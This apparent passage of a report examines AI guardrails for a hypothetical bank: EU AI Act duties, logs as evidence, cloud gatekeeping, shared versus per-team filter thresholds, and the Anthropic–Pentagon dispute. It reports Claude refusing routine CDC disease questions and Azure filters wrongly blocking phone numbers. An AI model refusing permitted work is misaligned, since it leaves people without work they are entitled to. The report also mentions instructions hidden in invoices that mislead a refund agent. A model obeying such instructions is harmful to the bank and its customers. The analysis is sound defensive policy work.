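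If a customer turns an ordinary finished system into a high-risk one, the customer becomes its legal provider, and the original provider must normally supply documentation and assistance. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one. If the seller of a ready-made chat assistant did this, a bank that adapted the assistant to assess loans could take on all the provider's duties without any right to the documents it needs to fulfil them.

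Guardrails can also help determine whether a system is legal. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for that purpose, as well as general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The regulation gives prompt guardrails, content filters and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. If the bank launched a public image generator and removed its filters, it could be offering a banned product.

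A failure might involve two regulators. The EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and most systems that a model's developer builds on them. A national authority would normally supervise the bank's own application. If the bank's Gemini-based assistant failed, the AI Office could examine Google's model while the national authority examined how the bank had used it.

### What a guardrail and its logs can prove

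After a failure, the bank will need records of its controls. AWS requires a customer claiming its indemnity to supply enough records to show that the claim qualifies, and Microsoft requires proof that its conditions were met. Regulators and courts are likely to ask for similar evidence, but each kind of record provides only part of what they need.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
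|---|---|---|
| Guardrail version | Which checks and thresholds applied | Whether they suited the application |
| Filter log | What the filter decided, and when | Whether the decision was right |
| Gateway log | Which tool calls the rules allowed | Whether other calls bypassed the gateway |
| Test report | How the system handled the test cases | How it handles real customers |

A reliable log may also be evidence against the bank. Suppose the gateway allowed the £1,900 payment because somebody at the bank had typed a limit of £2,000 instead of £200. The log would show that the rented control worked as configured and that the bank made the mistake.

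Logs from a filter that only reports what it finds could also be used against the customer. AWS and Google withdraw their indemnities if the customer knew, or should have known, that an output was likely to infringe somebody's rights. An alert that nobody read could be evidence that the bank should have known. A regulator might draw the same conclusion from months of ignored warnings about merchants' notes. A team that tries out a filter in this mode should therefore decide who will read the alerts and when the filter will start blocking.

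Cloud providers' logs are a poor substitute for the bank's own. Providers delete most abuse-monitoring data after 30 to 90 days, but the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The bank must also decide whether to store customers' messages along with the filter's decisions. Without the messages, nobody can check later whether the decisions were right, but keeping them gives the bank another collection of customers' complaints to protect.

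Settings alone will not prove that a safeguard was adequate. Under the new EU bans, safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden images or make them sufficiently unlikely. Demonstrating this requires test results, preferably from someone other than the seller. But Google's standard terms let customers benchmark its services while forbidding them to let a third party do so. Testing the bank's own application may not count as benchmarking Google's service, but a bank that wants an outside laboratory to measure Model Armor's miss rate should get Google's permission first. AWS allows outside benchmarks if the customer discloses how to repeat them and lets AWS benchmark the customer's products in return.

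### Should governments make cloud providers the gatekeepers?

Cloud providers know who their business customers are, hold records of what they run and can cut them off. Heim and colleagues, whose work Ansari summarises, propose that governments use this position by having companies that supply computing power act as regulatory intermediaries. These companies would keep systems secure, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce the rules. Egan and Heim argue that the US government should require them to check the identity of customers developing advanced AI. Banks already run such checks on their customers to prevent money laundering.

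Identity checks are easiest when a few large customers train models over weeks or months. Ansari thinks the idea can extend to models in everyday use, since the same companies run them. But a provider would then have to handle huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software, and nobody has worked out how.

Cloud providers already do some of these jobs under their own terms, by screening traffic and suspending customers. Under the proposal, they would also answer to a regulator. For example, AWS might have to confirm that the bank's mortgage system had run with the required guardrail, and suspend the system if it had not. AWS's confirmation would be stronger evidence than the bank's word, but AWS would be checking a control that it sells, for a customer whose business it wants to keep, so the regulator would need some way to check AWS as well.

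Monitoring individual requests raises a serious privacy objection because, unlike monitoring a training run, it reveals what people ask. Bernabei and colleagues, also cited by Ansari, warn that privacy can be a major obstacle even where monitoring is technically possible. A compromise would be to report only customers' settings, such as which filters were on. A regulator could then check the bank's baseline policy without reading any complaints, but it could not tell whether a customer was using the model for fraud.

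Open-weight models limit the proposal further. Ansari cites Alexander's argument that capable open-weight models make control through a few large suppliers partly obsolete, and Gomes's warning that restricting access to them can simply move the risk elsewhere. The bank would deal with the gatekeeper every day, but a fraudster could avoid it by running such a model on a private computer. The proposal is therefore better suited to making legitimate companies keep their safeguards on than to stopping determined criminals.

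## One standard for everyone or settings for each use

A government that made cloud providers enforce safeguards would still have to decide whether every customer should have the same settings. The bank's headquarters faces the same choice for its own teams. The refund team would be glad to let someone else choose its filters, but the fraud desk can't work with the filters that suit everyone else.

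### The case for one standard

Most application teams know little about AI safety and have a product to finish. The refund team understands payments, but it may never have heard of an indirect prompt attack, and its agent would seem to work perfectly without a check for one. A central standard that includes the check protects the team's customers even if the team doesn't know to add it.

Even competent teams make mistakes, and a large company has many teams. If each of 100 teams has a 98% chance of configuring its guardrail correctly, and their mistakes are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one gets it wrong (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). An attacker who can try all 100 applications needs to find only one misconfigured guardrail. A gap in the canteen assistant may be harmless unless the assistant can reach the same customer records as the refund agent.

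Central control also makes repairs faster. If researchers publish a new way to hide instructions in an invoice, headquarters can update one guardrail that afternoon. If it had to ask 300 teams to make the change, and 95% did so within a week, 15 applications would still be exposed. An auditor can also review one policy and a list of exceptions instead of 300 configurations.

InfoQ's *Governing AI in the Cloud* recommends "policy as code", which means writing rules in files that software checks automatically, so that compliance doesn't depend on manual review. It also recommends making controls easy for developers to use and searching for "shadow AI", the AI tools that staff use without the company's knowledge. Staff tend to use more of these tools when rules get in the way of their work.

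### The case for separate settings

Some people work largely with text that filters block. Fraud investigators read threats, doctors write about overdoses and sexual histories, and content moderators review abuse all day. A general filter can be useless to them even when it works as intended.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how, in 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Questions about dangerous diseases are routine at the agency but could look alarming coming from an anonymous member of the public. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to allow the agency's use, and the court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the outcome.

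In another case, Rehman (2025) reported in the Microsoft support forum post *Default Content Filters Blocking Legitimate Personal Data in Real-Time GPT Bots* that Azure's default filters sometimes blocked or changed messages containing phone numbers. Transcripts went missing from emails, and text messages went out with wrong or default values. A Microsoft moderator suggested a custom filter and, if that failed, applying for looser filtering. The diagnosis is uncertain because none of Azure's four harm categories covers phone numbers and nobody in the thread identified the check responsible. But a company could easily overlook the cause, since the damage appeared in emails and text messages rather than at the filter.

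Customers' languages and laws also differ. A threshold that works in English may miss most harmful prompts in Burmese, as Tasawong and colleagues found. German law bans most public displays of Nazi symbols, while American law generally permits them, so a bank with customers in both countries might want a different image filter in each.

A strict filter can even reduce safety if it drives people away. Say a lenient filter catches 70% of harmful requests and a strict one catches 90%. If the strict filter pushes a share *s* of the work onto personal chatbots that the company can't see, it catches only 90% × (1 − *s*) of the total. Once *s* exceeds about 22%, the lenient filter would catch more. The real threshold is probably lower, because the staff who switch will tend to be those who handle the worst material.

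### What a shared threshold costs

Much of this disagreement is about the costs of two kinds of error, which a simple rule can compare. Let *p* be the probability that a message is harmful. Blocking a harmless message costs C_false, and letting a harmful one through costs C_miss. Blocking is cheaper on average when *p* × C_miss is greater than (1 − *p*) × C_false, or

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

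The blocking threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false positive, so the bank can score the two errors on any scale. For the public assistant, a false positive scores 1 because a customer has to rephrase a question, and a miss scores 99 because the exchange may end up in a newspaper. The assistant should therefore block any message with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. For the fraud desk, a false positive scores 5 because it delays an investigation, and a miss scores 20 because only trained staff see the result. The desk should therefore block any message with more than a 20% chance of being harmful.

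Both applications might receive a message with a 10% chance of being harmful. At the public assistant, the average loss would be 9.9 from letting it through and 0.9 from blocking it. At the fraud desk, the average loss would be 2 from letting it through and 4.5 from blocking it. Any shared threshold would therefore lead to the wrong decision at one of them.

The next table extends this to 1,000 messages for each application, with probabilities spread evenly between 1% and 20%. It shows how much each application would lose by not using its own ideal threshold.

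| Threshold | Public assistant | Fraud desk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 20%, set separately | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% for both | 0 | 2,375 | 2,375 |
| 4.8% for both | 380 | 1,520 | 1,900 |
| 20% for both | 9,500 | 0 | 9,500 |

Adding the two applications' costs together gives a best shared threshold of 6 / (6 + 119), or 4.8%. This costs only a fifth less than the strictest threshold. With these figures, a bank limited to one setting should choose one near the strict end. If the fraud desk handled ten times as many of these doubtful messages as the public assistant, the best shared threshold would rise to about 15%.

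Separate thresholds cost even less if each team picks the right one. But if the public assistant's team copied the fraud desk's setting, the bank would lose 9,500 to save 2,375. Letting both teams choose would therefore reduce expected losses only if the chance of that mistake was below 25%. With ten ordinary teams and one fraud desk, each ordinary team's chance of making it would have to be below 2.5%. Headquarters therefore has a good reason to grant looser settings itself instead of letting every team choose.

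Applying the rule takes some care because filters don't output *p*. A "high confidence" label is not a probability, and the chance that an alarm is correct depends on how common harm is in the traffic. In the earlier example, only 8% of the prompt-attack detector's alarms were correct. The public assistant should still block on those alarms because 8% is well above its 1% threshold, even though 11 of every 12 blocked customers would have done nothing wrong. The fraud desk should not block on them because 8% is below its threshold.

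A looser threshold also won't help with blackmail letters. They trigger a violence filter at any setting, even though an investigator who asks for a summary is unlikely to hurt anyone. To summarize these letters, the fraud desk needs an exemption for its kind of work.

### The Pentagon refuses a supplier's limits

The bank can exempt its fraud desk from its own policy, but not from the model developer's terms. The US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, tried to remove such terms in a dispute with Anthropic that has reached two courts.

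American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's policy for the defence department was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote surveillance law.

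On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with the company. In early March, the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

On the government version of Claude, these limits existed only in the contract, unlike a content filter. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and could not change a model or shut it down after delivering it. A monitor scored prompts for risk but could not intervene, and Anthropic had no access to the scores.

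#### Two rulings

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and misapplied a law about sabotage by adversaries. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin noted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

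In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) explains their reasoning. The 2018 law covers the risk that somebody may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic had no remote kill switch, but it shaped Claude's behaviour whenever it trained a new version, and the department could not keep using an old version forever. The majority also held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its opinions.

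Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deliberate subversion and deception, not a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between giving in and being officially declared a security threat.

#### The arguments beneath the law

The government's supporters argue that the armed forces cannot rely on a supplier that reserves a say over lawful operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and criticised Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty such a supplier creates. According to Under Secretary Emil Michael, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to request an exception. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told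 the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

Anthropic argues that a developer knows its model's weaknesses and should state them before the customer relies on the model. Amodei also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the appeals ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, similarly warns of greater uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

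Swingle's concern about new red lines is valid for any customer, including the bank, because a developer can change both its terms and its model. That is a good reason to choose a different supplier or negotiate a longer contract, but a much weaker reason to stop other companies from using the supplier. The two courts disagreed mainly about how far the law allows the government to go beyond taking its own business elsewhere.

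Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Until it does, the designation under the 2018 law stands.

### Depending on one provider

A customer that rejects its supplier's limits needs another supplier, and switching takes time. The Pentagon gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. A bank that rents its models, filters, gateway and tests from one cloud provider would have to replace all of them to switch.

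Using a single provider also makes failures coincide. Suppose each filter on the market has a 10% chance of missing a new attack. If the bank's three applications share one filter, there is a 10% chance that all three are exposed. If they use three filters with independent weaknesses, there is a 27% chance that at least one application is exposed, but only a 0.1% chance that all of them are. The average number of exposed applications is the same in both cases. Variety therefore helps a bank that could survive one failure but not three at once, and does little for a bank that any single breach would ruin.

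Policies are hard to move between providers because each uses different filter categories, scales and rules of precedence. Rules written in Cedar should be easier to move, since the language is open source, but they name AWS gateways and tools that the bank would have to replace. The bank can fully own a plain description of what each application must block, along with a few hundred labelled examples for tuning any provider's filter.

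Prices are a smaller worry while the providers are competing for customers. Amazon is betting on stronger safeguards and lower prices as Microsoft and Google close the gap, according to AFP's *Amazon Banks on Trust to Drive Business Adoption of AI Agents* (2026). But a customer that can't leave isn't protected from later price rises. If moving would cost the bank £300,000 and it expects to use the controls for three more years, its provider could raise the annual bill by almost £100,000 before moving became worthwhile. Hinchcliffe (2026) argues in *AWS Finally Brings the AI Fight* that AWS now wants to govern the work that customers' agents do as well as supply the computing. Moving would cost the bank more if AWS held more of its rules.

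#### Garman's emergency brake

Garman, AWS's chief executive, thinks companies should put most of their effort into these built-in controls. *Amazon's AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches* (Bensinger, 2026) reports a blog post in which he compares an AI kill switch to a car's emergency brake. Drivers keep it as a last resort and rely mainly on the ordinary brakes, steering and suspension, which engineers design to work together. He wants companies to build AI systems the same way, with limits that hold whatever the model does.

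The argument is sound for something like refunds. If a misled agent paid out £190 every second and staff took five minutes to notice and stop it, the bank would lose £57,000. A gateway limit on total refunds would stop the agent much sooner, without anyone having to notice.

Garman runs a company that sells the ordinary brakes, though. A car's emergency brake is useful partly because it can work when the main brakes fail, a point Garman didn't make. If the bank's only way to stop its agent is a rule in an AWS gateway, a fault in that gateway could disable both the agent's limits and the means of stopping it. The bank should also be able to cancel the agent's access inside its own payments system, and should practise doing so.

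### Compromises

The usual compromise is a fixed minimum that teams can add to but not weaken, which is how AWS combines its guardrails. This works for teams that want more protection than headquarters requires, but not for the fraud desk, which wants less. If headquarters lowers the minimum to suit the fraud desk, the refund team, which configures nothing, gets the weaker filter too.

Headquarters can avoid this by keeping the minimum and the default separate. In the earlier example, the minimum could allow thresholds up to 20% while every new application started at the stricter 1%. A team that needed a looser setting would have to ask for it. On platforms where a department can change the setting without asking, the bank would need to restrict who has permission to change it.

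Garman's post offers another useful compromise, which is to give an agent at most the permissions of the person operating it. This single rule produces different limits. A clerk who may approve refunds of up to £100 would have an agent with a £100 limit, and a manager's agent could go higher. The rule doesn't cover an agent that works through complaints overnight with nobody operating it, so the bank would have to give that agent its own limit.

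#### Exemptions for an approved use

An exemption is safest when it covers a kind of work rather than a whole team or model. The fraud desk's exemption could be limited to letters in its case system, read by trained investigators in an application that can't send messages. If somebody later connected that application to email, the exemption would no longer apply. Without these conditions, somebody could use a setting meant for reading threats to help send them.

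The decision should also be based on the work involved. Microsoft's approval rule can depend on a customer's commercial relationship with Microsoft, but a bank's own committee can ask what its investigators need to read. It should decide before they need the answer. According to Michael, the Pentagon found it unacceptable to seek approval by telephone in the middle of a task, and an investigator handling a kidnapping threat would not want to wait for a committee either.

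#### Exceptions that expire

Exceptions pile up because nobody has a reason to remove them. A company that grants five a month and never cancels any will have 180 after three years, many of them for projects that have ended. If each exception expired after six months and teams renewed a third of them each time, the number would level off at about 45, which is few enough for one person to review.

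If an exception expires on a Friday night, the fraud desk could stay blocked all weekend. To prevent this, headquarters should name an owner for each exception, warn that person a few weeks before it expires, and let exceptions expire only during working hours.

#### Logging before blocking

The bank can estimate *p* on its own traffic by running a new filter in a mode that only records its decisions. Staff could read 200 flagged messages and count how many were harmful. If they found 16, or 8%, the true share would probably be between 5% and 13%. That range is above the public assistant's 1% threshold and below the fraud desk's 20%, so a rough count is enough to decide both cases.

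Harmful messages get through during the trial, so headquarters should not use this method for the refund limit. The bank would pay out refunds above the limit while staff were still collecting data. It can instead enforce the limit from the first day and have someone check the refused refunds for mistakes.
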